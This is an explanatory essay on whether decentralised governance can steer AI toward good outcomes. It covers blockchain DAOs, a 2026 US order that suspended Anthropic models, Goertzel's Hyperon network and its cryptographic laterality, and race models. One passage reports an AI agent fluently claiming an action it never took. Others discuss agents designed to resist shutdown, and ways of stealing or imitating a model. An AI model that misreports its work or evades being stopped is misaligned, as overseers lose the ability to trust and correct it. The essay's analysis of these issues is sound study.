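# Decentralised Governance of Global AI Networks: Can It Steer AI Development Towards Good Outcomes?

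## What decentralised governance of AI networks means, and why people propose it

Decentralised governance is rule-making in which no person, company or state can decide alone. In AI, the term covers many arrangements, including software networks whose members vote on changes, and international bodies in which governments, companies and researchers agree on standards. Much of the discussion concerns AI networks, which are groups of AI systems, or of computers running one system, that work together and belong to different owners.

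Supporters believe that nobody can guarantee advanced AI will be good for people, but that the way people arrange control over it might change the odds of a good outcome. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought a guarantee unlikely for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. They looked for ways to make a friendly outcome more probable. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, also proposes a network of general AI that nobody owns.

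The claim is comparative, so a decentralised arrangement can be slow, clumsy and occasionally corrupt and still be worth having if the companies or states that would otherwise decide would do worse. Even a fair and open arrangement can leave people worse off if it keeps a dangerous system running that a company would have switched off.

### Hardware, ownership and decisions

Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026), in *Defining Decentralization*, found no definition of "decentralised" that computer scientists share. Their main example is federated learning, in which each participant trains a model on its own data and sends only the resulting updates to a central server, which combines them. Researchers often call this decentralised because the data stay where they are, yet every participant depends on one server. Szeląg and colleagues want anyone who uses the word to first name an anchor, such as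 ownership or authority, and then count the system's separate centres under that anchor, which may be only one even if the system runs on a thousand machines.

Whether an AI system is decentralised depends mainly on where the hardware is, who owns the machines and the model, and who makes the decisions. A system can easily be decentralised in one of these respects but not in others. For example, OpenAI trained its model GPT-4.5 in several data centres at once, but coordinated the whole run itself. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call such a run "distributed" and reserve "decentralised" for training in which a community supplies the computers and no central body coordinates them.

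Many people can own an AI system without sharing in decisions about it. When a firm releases an open-weights model, it publishes the model's learned parameters so that anyone can run or alter a copy. But the firm alone chose the training data and decides whether there will be a successor. Bittensor, a blockchain-based market for AI work, spreads both hardware and ownership over many people, although three key-holders have run it.

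In an essay that the Foundation for Economic Education republished as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, also distinguished systems that have a single agreed state from those that don't. Two groups of people can speak English differently without causing a problem, because a language has no single official state. A blockchain does have one, so its users need a way to settle disagreements, and much of the field's vocabulary describes how they do it.

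### The vocabulary, in one small network

Suppose forty people in different towns link their computers to run a translation service called Ferry. They need a record of who did which job and who paid for it, but none of them trusts any other to keep it. So every computer holds a copy, and a new entry counts only when the computers agree on it. This shared record, which no single computer can rewrite, is called a blockchain.

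Customers pay in Ferry's own token, a tradable digital unit that exists as an entry in the record. Some members act as validators, who send the same sentence to several computers, compare the translations and score them. Each validator must first lock up 100 tokens as a stake. Validators earn fees for honest scoring and lose part of their stake if they approve gibberish. Many real blockchains rely on the same mix of fees and penalties, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how each technology can benefit the other.

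Ferry's members also have to set prices and choose which translation model to run. They vote through the blockchain, and software carries out some of their decisions, such as charging a new price once it wins the vote. That makes Ferry a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO.

Deciding who gets a vote is the hard part. If each account has one vote, Mara, a member, can open forty false accounts and control 41 of 80 votes. This is a Sybil attack, in which someone gains influence by posing as many participants. Ferry can block it by counting tokens instead of accounts, since Mara gains no votes by dividing her tokens among 41 names. But people rarely hold equal numbers of tokens. If 10,000 tokens exist, and the founder holds 4,000 and two early investors hold 1,100 each, those three have 62 per cent of the votes and can together outvote the other 37 members.

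The only remedy left to people who lose a vote is to fork the network, which means copying its software and record and running their own version under different rules. They may struggle to persuade Ferry's customers to move to the new version, even though making the copy is easy.

A blockchain does not by itself guarantee decentralisation, and *Counterweights and Complementarities* (2026) makes this point about AI in particular. Buterin listed several ways control can become concentrated again unnoticed. For example, every computer may run the same faulty program, or a single exchange that holds tokens for its customers may end up with 70 per cent of the stake. Allen and colleagues count a system as decentralised when no single entity or small cluster can exert meaningful control over it. They note that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only" by that standard.

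Ferry's votes govern only Ferry itself. Other proposals aim to spread authority over AI that companies run centrally. The hardware and ownership would stay as they are, but more people would have a say. For example, members of the public might help write a model's rules, or outside bodies might test it before release. When governments, companies, researchers and civil society share the rule-making, it is usually called multi-stakeholder governance.

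The difference matters because frontier models, the most capable at a given time, come from companies that run them centrally, so even excellent rules for Ferry would not affect those companies. In *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center (2026) mapped nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards, and found alternatives everywhere except in chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training. Allen and colleagues likewise report that decentralised governance has yet to see real adoption in mainstream AI.

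### The fear of concentrated power

People propose decentralisation mainly because they fear that a few companies, or a state with leverage over them, will decide who may use AI and for what. There was an example of this in June 2026.

On 9 June the American company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government sent a letter citing national security and ordering the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for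 everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says it tested weaker models and found that they could do the same. Anthropic is an interested party, however, and outsiders had little to check its account against. Three days after the order, Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) pointed out that nobody had published the letter and that its trigger was in dispute. Hoefer was more concerned that a series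 of individual enforcement decisions can become a rule before anyone has designed one, without the notice and chance to comment that ordinary rulemaking gives affected people.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, numbering more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions, and that some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch".

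For nearly three weeks, one US government department used a letter to keep a model with hundreds of millions of users unavailable. The department gave the public no chance to comment first, and its order also cut off users in other countries, whom the US government does not represent. Supporters of decentralisation can fairly point to that. The case gives much weaker support to the idea that the remedy is a network that nobody can switch off. Anthropic itself held that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. Under the settlement, Anthropic kept running the models but shared some authority with organisations that were already powerful. It promised government evaluators early access to new models and began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

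Concentrated control has weaknesses besides arbitrary orders. Buterin argued that a system with many independent parts is less likely to fail by accident and is harder to attack, since a blackmailer has to threaten ten people at once instead of one. He added that its participants find it harder to collude against everyone else. Kryś and colleagues think cheap, collectively owned models could also protect individuals and nations from losing economic and political power to a few providers.

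Buterin also saw a difficulty with his own argument. People praised the Ethereum community for agreeing on an emergency fix and installing it within six days, but a community that can coordinate that fast for a good purpose can also do so for a bad one. Yet if it couldn't coordinate at all, it would have no way to stop anything.

### The fear of a system that nobody can stop

Critics of decentralisation argue that if an AI system has no owner, there may be nobody to answer for the harm it does or to turn it off. According to *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (2026), every major framework for governing AI assumes there is a developer, deployer or operator whom the authorities can identify and compel. The paper divides AI into six layers, including training, computing power and ownership. It argues that partial decentralisation in several layers can together create a "governance vacuum", in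 which systems are important enough to need rules but there is nobody to whom the rules can be applied.

Software on a decentralised network can be hard for anyone to stop. An early example came in 2016, when an attacker was draining The DAO, an investment fund that consisted largely of code on the Ethereum blockchain. The code would keep running whoever objected, and halting it took a contested fork of the entire network, as *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) recounts. The same paper describes AI agents, programs that pursue goals by taking actions, built on similar foundations. An agent can run inside a sealed part of a processor and create its own cryptographic keys there, so that even the person who launched it cannot read its state or sign in its place. Since 2024, a system called Spore.fun has run agents that hold their own digital wallets, issue tokens to pay their running costs and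 create successor agents. A model provider, a chip maker, a computing network and many token holders all help keep such an agent running, but none of them can stop it. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, call this resistance to being overridden "agentic sovereignty".

Liability becomes unclear in the same way. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an agent's owner may die while the agent keeps running, or may hide behind shell companies or a decentralised network. An agent might also vote in a DAO and help approve a faulty software upgrade that costs people money. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), no current framework settles whether the model's developer, the agent's operator or the DAO should pay.

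Open weights raise the worry even without a blockchain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that a model's risks spread internationally and irreversibly once its developer releases the weights, and that users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. It also lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing AI agents. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, it could not have recalled them after the letter of 12 June. That would have been disastrous if the government was right about the danger, though reassuring if it was wrong.

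It is less clear how far the danger has already arrived. Running an open-weights model at large scale still takes specialised chips, mostly in big data centres, and Kryś and colleagues point out that authorities can intervene at those sites. Authorities would lose that option if a peer-to-peer network trained and ran models with no central point. When Kryś and colleagues wrote in mid-2025, no training protocol was fully decentralised, though some developers had stated this as their goal.

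### Three questions to ask of any arrangement

Neither fear can be weighed in general, because so much depends on what a particular arrangement controls. Three questions help.

Decentralised governance may not reach the most powerful AI systems. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weights models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, and Kryś and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to keep their lead because they can adopt any method that decentralised projects invent. Vance-Law and Bligen reply that the decentralised alternatives do not depend on matching the frontier. This holds if the aim is to give people useful AI that no company can withdraw, but it does little to address concerns about what the most powerful systems will do.

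A vote in a decentralised network is binding when software executes the result or a court enforces it, but not if a key-holder can ignore it or the losers can fork the system and carry on as before. Government oversight can also be non-binding. For example, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers offer frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners.

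A governance structure can bind its members perfectly without making decisions that are better for people at large. It may serve a narrow interest, which political scientists call capture. *Toward Web 4.0* argues that if AI agents gather enough voting power in a DAO, the outcomes may reflect the preferences of the few companies that operate the models. Even without capture, members can make decisions that harm people outside the group. Ferry's forty members could vote unanimously to sell their translations to a fraud ring, and none of the ring's victims would have had a vote.

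## Goertzel's case for a decentralised network of general AI

Ben Goertzel has argued for decentralised AI since the World Wide Web appeared in the mid-1990s. In 2001 and 2002 he tried to combine distributed computing with strong encryption, but concluded that the technology was not ready. He now leads SingularityNET, a blockchain platform for AI services, where he and his colleagues are building the network on which he thinks AGI should run.

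Goertzel's claims have become stronger over time. In 2012 he and Joel Pitt gave loose reasons for developing AGI in public, which they acknowledged were intuitive. By 2026 he was arguing that a particular design for an ownerless network is humanity's best chance of avoiding catastrophe.

### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel and Pitt listed nine methods for making AGI friendlier to people, three of them collective. Four others concern the AGI's design and upbringing: it should be able to learn ethics in several ways, have patient human teachers, keep stable goals, and go through its early self-improvement slowly, with people closely involved. The remaining two concern timing: theory of AGI ethics should advance alongside the software, and serious work should begin early, while slow hardware still limits the pace.

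One collective method is to connect AGI closely to the "global brain", meaning people, computers and the Internet viewed as one information system. Many people could teach an AGI at once, for instance by playing alongside it in virtual worlds, and online tools could collect their views on what its goals should be. Goertzel and Pitt give the example of the New Zealand Police, who in 2007 let the public help draft a new policing law on a wiki.

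Goertzel and Pitt also wanted better tools for reaching agreement, because they doubted that the Internet of 2012 was adequate. It sorted people into like-minded groups and encouraged short messages. Their model was a method that helped to end apartheid peacefully in South Africa, in which opponents worked through possible futures together in great detail. They hoped to reach a "coherent blended volition", a new set of values in which each side recognises enough of its own. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed instead that software should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Goertzel and Pitt objected that people's wishes might never converge. Attempts to blend values could fail for the same reason, but people who negotiate at least find out when they have failed to agree, while a program that extrapolates their wishes might hide the disagreement.

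The last collective method is to create a community of AGIs with similar ethics, so that if one goes wrong, the others can restrain it. This works best if they are about equally powerful and can inspect one another's thinking. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that it would fail against a member that suddenly became far more intelligent and changed its values in the process.

Goertzel and Pitt preferred open development partly because they distrusted any elite that claims to know what is best for everyone. A closed group can lose a member to a rival or give in to outside force, and its code gets less criticism than public code. But terrorists could fork an open project and build something terrible. Goertzel and Pitt observed that terrorists had made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in print, and thought this was because they rarely have the skills to turn published research into working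 systems. That barrier looks lower now. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel reports that many people he met at the AGI-26 conference in San Francisco were asking AI agents to turn published papers, including his own, into AGI code.

Goertzel and Pitt said that neither approach was a panacea and that nobody could weigh the two rigorously. They were more confident that government bans would fail. Other countries can detect a nuclear test from far away by its physical effects, but a secret AGI project would be much harder to discover.

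### Ledgers and councils

Other designs try to give a decentralised system firmer rules. Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, used published lists of the ways AI could go wrong to develop eleven "axioms" for preventing them. Most of the axioms use a blockchain, for example to store ethical rules so that nobody could alter them and to record which components an AI had used. A dangerous AGI might emerge too fast for people to react, so Carlson relies on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. Society could also deny resources to an AI that misbehaved.

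Carlson found no solution for some cases, such as an attacker who already has the means to do harm, and no guaranteed solution for AI that takes over people's work. An AI might also gain almost unlimited control without breaking any rule, by persuading enough people to trade their resources to it. A blockchain can protect a rule from being changed, but it can't enforce that rule on a system that runs elsewhere.

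In *Participatory Framework for a Global AGI Constitution*, Smitsman, Goertzel and colleagues put more trust in institutions. They propose a democratically formed Global AGI Governance Council that could intervene when AGI posed a clear and imminent threat to public safety. An Ethics Council would advise it, and blockchain-based tools would let many more people take part in decisions. But the Governance Council could not intervene in an ownerless network unless the network's designers had built in a way to do so.

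### Seven hinges

Goertzel wrote *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* in reply to plans that Anthropic and OpenAI had published for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their more capable successors. Anthropic wanted the leading laboratories to keep the option of slowing down or pausing together, with ways to verify that everyone had stopped. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead, and wanted defensive uses of AI to grow faster than offensive ones. Goertzel thinks each company has mistaken one part of the solution for all of it.

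Goertzel's standard is "acatastrophe", which means that AI never destroys or gravely harms humanity, however alien its aims. AI can meet this standard without sharing human values, and he believes the right architecture can achieve it more reliably than any attempt to make a machine love people.

Goertzel proposes running Hyperon on ASI:Chain. Hyperon is a software framework for building AGI. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *OpenCog Hyperon* as a mostly new version of OpenCog, the open-source project that Goertzel and Pitt had used for their examples. It combines neural networks, logical reasoning under uncertainty, and programs that evolve through trial and selection, all working on a shared store of knowledge called the Atomspace. ASI:Chain is a blockchain that the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance, which Goertzel also heads, is developing so that Hyperon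 can run on many owners' computers with nobody in charge of the whole system.

Whether such a network would be safer than a company's data centre depends, according to Goertzel, on seven conditions that he calls hinges.

*Chokepoint* is the question of whether the first AGI will need giant data centres, which governments can find and limit. Goertzel expects it to run on ordinary, scattered machines. Most commercial neural networks learn by backpropagation, which sends corrections back through the whole network, whereas Hyperon can use methods such as predictive coding, in which learning is more local. If that works at scale, governments cannot enforce a pause, and people can choose only between kinds of scattered AI. This argument is somewhat circular, because people like Goertzel help make a pause unenforceable by building AGI that escapes it. Anyone who favours a pause can therefore treat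 his prediction as a reason to stop him. He answers that capabilities reach everyone within months, whoever leads. For now, the evidence on the most advanced systems is against him, since Vance-Law and Bligen found no decentralised alternative to frontier-scale training.

Goertzel thinks the central issue is *forkability*, which is whether someone can copy the AGI and run it alone for their own purposes. An open-weights model is easy to fork, but he thinks a copy of the Hyperon software would be much less useful because the intelligence would lie in the live network. That network would include a constantly updated model of the world, agents that trade services and records of who is reliable.

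*Lead-scaling* refers to whether the network's lead grows as people join, or whether a small splinter group can catch up with few resources. Goertzel expects newcomers to make the whole network improve faster, so that someone who steals a copy keeps falling further behind.

Goertzel's hopes for forkability and lead-scaling are hard to reconcile with his view of hardware. If the network can run on ordinary computers, so can a fork, and the network's only protection is what its members know and how they cooperate. He concedes that a determined state could sometimes rebuild enough of that advantage on its own.

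*Observability* is whether people can tell what a near-AGI is doing, including whether it has secretly rewritten its own code. With a large neural network, people mostly infer its goals from its behaviour. Hyperon's logic engine produces a chain of steps that a person can read, and Hyperon's evolved components are ordinary programs. *Takeoff* is how fast AI improves once it starts improving itself. Goertzel does not claim to know how fast that will be, but he thinks people could follow a series of small, readable changes more easily than a sudden jump inside a neural network.

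Readable reasoning helps only if somebody can keep up with it, and a global network would produce far more than people could read. The reasoning may also be the wrong thing to check. A reader who commented on Goertzel's essay described an AI agent that fluently reported completing an action that had never taken place. A separate checker exposed the false report by comparing it with the actual state of the system. A network with many independent owners is well placed to supply such checkers, so the anecdote supports the decentralised part of Goertzel's design more than the logical part.

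*Offence–defence* is the question of whether an early advantage in AI helps attackers or defenders more. Goertzel compares his network to an immune system, in which thousands of independent participants look for faults and quickly repair them in the open. He admits that this fails where harm is irreversible, especially in engineered biology. He imagines a case where an AGI only a tenth as intelligent as the global network is enough for a group to design a pathogen that kills most of humanity. The defenders would have to be ahead in every field, because a brief lead in one would be enough for the attackers. Goertzel adds that secrecy inside a big company gives no robust protection against this either, because of espionage and reverse engineering.

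*Stewardship* is whether those in charge want what is good for people and are competent enough to bring it about. Goertzel argues that a company ultimately serves its shareholders and a state seeks its own dominance, while a decentralised network pursues some blend of what its participants want, which should be closer to the general welfare. But the participants are likely to be people who hold tokens, run machines or write code, and most people do none of these things. Goertzel acknowledges that the largest token holders can capture a network that weights votes by stake. He wants ASI:Chain to give weight to reputation and to set constitutional limits on what the collective may do, though he calls capture an unsolved problem. SingularityNET's votes, covered below, give some idea of how hard capture is to prevent.

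Goertzel links the hinges into a "decision spine". If AGI needs no giant data centres, nobody can stop it from spreading, and some form of decentralisation is inevitable. If nobody can usefully copy the network, the main danger shifts from lone thieves to the people who govern it. If the network also keeps its lead, it can contain most of the remaining attackers. And if its workings are visible, its members can notice and correct mistakes. The result is a "constitutional collective" instead of a single ruler.

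This argument depends on many steps all holding. If five such steps were each 80 per cent likely and independent, all five would hold only about a third of the time. This does not necessarily defeat the argument, because Goertzel claims only that his network is a better bet than a secretive company or many uncoordinated open-weights models. But he does not compare it with a company that runs its AI under outside inspection, with a legal duty to stop when the inspectors find danger. Such an AI could be both observable and easy to switch off, and he has not shown that his network would be safer.

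### Cryptographic laterality

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes making the network hard to fork through what he calls cryptographic laterality. This means identifying the part of the system that makes it most capable and never letting that part exist in one place.

Goertzel would start with inference control, the part of Hyperon that chooses which logical step to try next. From any set of facts, a logic engine can take a huge number of valid steps, most of which are not useful. No formula chooses well among them, so the system has to learn from past successes and failures. Goertzel expects lessons from biology, finance and other fields to merge into general habits of reasoning that could not be learned from any single field. A thief who copied one specialised machine would not get these habits, but could copy them if they were stored together in a file, so Goertzel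 wants to split them up by secret-sharing.

Secret-sharing is a standard method in cryptography, and small numbers are enough to show how it works. Suppose the secret is 7, and five nodes (computers in the network) are to hold it so that any three can recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks two random numbers, here 4 and 1, and uses them to write

f(x) = 7 + 4x + x²

keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Node 1 receives f(1), node 2 receives f(2), and so on. The five shares are 12, 2, 11, 5 and 1.

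Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three nodes can calculate its value at x = 0, which is the secret. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 take three times the first share, subtract three times the second and add the third. This gives 36 − 6 + 11 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 7.

A thief who steals only the shares of nodes 1 and 2 can calculate only 30 plus node 3's unknown share. If that share is 11, the secret is 7; if it is 12, the secret is 8. Every secret from 0 to 16 remains as likely as it was before the theft, so the two shares reveal nothing about the secret, however powerful the thief's computer. But if nodes 1, 2 and 3 combine their shares, they can work out the secret, and the other two nodes may never find out.

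The network also has to use the secret without exposing it. Goertzel relies on secure multiparty computation for this, in which nodes calculate with their shares and reveal only the result. Suppose someone splits a second secret, 5, in the same way, and nodes 1, 2 and 3 receive the shares 10, 4 and 4. The network needs only the total of the two secrets. Each node adds its own two shares and takes the remainder, which gives 5, 6 and 15. The same calculation as before turns these into 15 − 18 + 15 = 12, which is the correct total of 7 and 5, and no node has seen either secret. In Goertzel's design, the result would be a narrow instruction, such as which source to consult next, and the policy behind it would stay split among the nodes.

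He expresses the goal as a condition. Let Cap stand for what the live network can do, and let Fork stand for the most that an attacker with a given budget and a given amount of time can do with everything stolen or reconstructed from it. Let θ be the level of ability at which a detached system could contribute to a catastrophe. The network is safe from theft when

Fork < θ < Cap.

The right-hand side means that the network is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and depends on its own rules to avoid one. The left-hand side is hard to guarantee, since attackers can combine what they steal with AI from elsewhere. If a freely available model is already close to θ, adding a small stolen part may be enough to push it past θ. θ may also be low in biology, Goertzel's own example.

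Spreading the work over many nodes does not help if one of them does all the substantive reasoning. Goertzel therefore requires "essential laterality", meaning that the reasoning fails when enough of the contributing nodes are missing. He also wants each task to require approval from the nodes whose knowledge it needs. A question that draws on biology, chemistry and security might require approval from trusted nodes in each field, along with independent validators and a governance quorum.

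Running the whole system this way would cost too much, so he divides it into four layers:

- The public layer contains open knowledge, published rules of logic and ordinary reasoning.
- The local-private layer contains each node's own data and its judgements about other nodes.
- The threshold-control layer contains the secret-shared policies, which nodes can use only by computing together.
- The governance-and-audit layer contains records of who approved what, proofs that disclose selected facts, powers to revoke access, and human review.

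Only the threshold-control layer needs heavy cryptography. Simple tasks use ordinary local reasoning, while riskier ones go to a small committee or a threshold number of nodes. Any task that could be relevant to a catastrophe needs a broad quorum and a governance review.

Goertzel argues that this protection need not make the network much less capable. There are many good ways to reason about a hard problem, so designers can choose the method that is hardest to steal from those within a small margin of the best, and lose no more than that margin. This works if at least one of those methods runs well when spread over many nodes. Goertzel has yet to demonstrate that one does. If the best method that can be spread this way were 30 per cent worse than one that fits on a single machine, rivals who ignored the danger would overtake the network.

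Goertzel identifies imitation as the main remaining attack. An attacker can query the network over a long period, record the answers and train a copy on them without breaking any encryption. Goertzel would limit and audit queries, plant test questions to expose copying, and keep changing the controller so that any imitation soon goes out of date. But limits on queries also burden honest users, and an attacker can get round them by posing as thousands of small customers.

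The scheme can also fail in ways that take less time. A properly authorised group of nodes can request something harmful and receive it. A Sybil attacker with enough nodes can form a quorum alone. A single debugging log that records the controller in readable form can ruin the scheme.

The protection is also missing at the beginning, before the network has built up the shared experience that would make it hard to copy. Goertzel expects the protection to strengthen as that experience accumulates. However, the condition has to hold at every stage, so protection must keep pace with capability, and the mathematics does not guarantee that it will.

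### What Hyperon has shown so far

Several parts of Goertzel's case depend on Hyperon matching the models that companies build. If it doesn't, governments can still find and limit the most capable AI, and the network will have no lead to maintain. Hyperon's readable reasoning would still be an advantage, but the system itself would matter less.

Performance results are scarce. In mid-2026 Goertzel described his team's current agents, called OmegaClaws, as "not yet an AGI". Each one wraps a large language model in Hyperon's memory and reasoning tools. He planned to improve them by adding one mechanism at a time, comparing each new version with its predecessor under matched conditions and keeping whatever helped. His team did not yet have the battery of tests this requires, but had designed ten environments, including a maze, a robot garden and a simulated society. Goertzel would not count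 a single impressive demonstration or a win on one narrow benchmark as progress. He hypothesised that the agents would speed up their own development, but acknowledged that this might prove false.

Searches of recent research found no benchmark scores for Hyperon, whereas leading models have public results on tests of general ability. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, reviews the evidence on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, including its results on ARC-AGI-3. In this test, an AI explores unfamiliar environments and works out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the test organisers' standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

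The blockchain is also at an early stage. The ASI Alliance opened a public version of ASI:Chain for developers on 26 November 2025, according to its press release, *ASI:Chain DevNet Launches With New Infrastructure for Autonomous Agents* (2025). When Goertzel wrote in mid-2026, the chain still had to move to a test network and then to full operation. He said, however, that his agents could already work together without a central controller on the older SingularityNET platform.

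The agents rely on language models, which is awkward for Goertzel's argument because he objects that these models are opaque and that the companies building them assume AGI needs enormous data centres. His team is gradually moving control from the language model to Hyperon's own components. Until that shift has gone much further, the agents' performance is little evidence of whether those components could reach the frontier by themselves.

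### Correcting a network that is hard to leave

Even if Hyperon succeeds and nobody can usefully copy it, the network might develop bad goals. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Goertzel said that a superintelligence might well become compassionate even from a nasty start, but that he had not quite managed to convince himself of this. Shapira objected that everyone acts in the same world, so one party's success can rule out another's. Goertzel dismissed this as a childish way to look at the universe. Wide ownership does not answer Shapira's objection, because a network with a million owners can also pursue a goal that conflicts with other people's, and its members need some way to correct the network.

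Ferry's outvoted members could fork the translation service and try to take its customers with them. A minority in Goertzel's network who thought the majority had gone wrong would lack this usual option, because the features that make the network useless to a thief would make it equally useless to them if they left. Goertzel intends the network to be more powerful than anything one person or group could run. But if a few large holders captured the votes, they would have little reason to fear that everyone else would leave.

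Stopping the network may be easier than leaving it. In the three-of-five example, if three nodes refuse to take part, the other two cannot compute anything. More generally, if *k* of *n* nodes must cooperate, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to halt the protected layer. With 1,000 nodes and a threshold of 700, an attacker would have to corrupt 700 nodes to steal the controller, but 301 nodes could shut it down by refusing to take part. A high threshold therefore makes the network harder to steal and easier to stop. It also lets 301 hostile or broken nodes stop a service that many people may rely on, which gives its operators a reason to lower the threshold.

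A shutdown of this kind would leave ordinary reasoning running in the other layers. It would also take much longer to arrange than a shutdown by one company. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone on its own, but three hundred owners in different countries would first have to hear of the danger, agree that it was real, and then perhaps give up the income from their machines.

Cryptographic laterality would also make the system less observable than Goertzel promised. He recommends Hyperon because people can read its reasoning, but the protected controller, which decides what the system thinks about next, would not normally exist in readable form. Auditors would see its instructions and some cryptographic proofs, and would have to infer its policy from its behaviour, much as they do with a neural network. A quorum could reassemble the controller for inspection, but it would then exist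 in one place, where someone could copy it.

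## What formal models say about spreading control over AI

Goertzel's case depends on the claim that many independent owners are safer than one. Economists and philosophers have studied this claim with simple mathematical models. The models leave out most of the real world, but they show under which assumptions extra actors make AI safer or more dangerous.

### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

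A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, but see a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than anything a team can gain by cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, so that *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, or

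s = µ/(en),

with complete safety whenever this comes to 1 or more. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams run a 50 per cent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 per cent risk. Halving the hostility removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent for five.

Teams that know more take more risks. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weak teams are the reckless ones. If all capabilities are public, what matters is the leader's margin Δ over the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake only by making its AI less safe than the leader's by Δ, and it prefers to lose once the leader's safety is down to Δ/*e*. A close race therefore makes for a dangerous winner. With hostility at 0.5, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

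| What teams know | *µ* = 1, two teams | *µ* = 1, five teams | *µ* = 5, two teams | *µ* = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it lowers the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Public knowledge of skill is safer than private knowledge at *µ* = 1 but more dangerous at *µ* = 5, and the risk is never higher than in either case when no team knows any team's skill, including its own.

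Armstrong and colleagues concluded that building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge would help. Later work mostly agrees that having fewer competitors is better. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They found that when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

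Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put numbers on a similar model. In the model, each of *N* labs counts only one *N*th of the danger its own speed creates, but keeps the whole benefit of a head start. Gan assumed that three racing labs would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under the same assumptions, the chance is 53 per cent with two labs and 81 per cent with four or five.

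The 75 per cent is an input from a published scenario, so the comparisons are more informative than the levels. The largest difference comes from a rule that sets one pace for every lab. The version that maximises the labs' joint profits stretches the 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent. If one lab slows down that much alone, the chance falls only to 57 per cent, because its rivals keep going. But the profit-maximising version leaves only 0.06 per cent of computing power for research on more capable AI. A rule that can delay the end point by no more than a year still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

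Gan's model also gives the strongest formal support for openness. If every lab published every finding immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. Real labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model counts only loss of control over AI as catastrophe, so it leaves out harm that people might do with the published findings.

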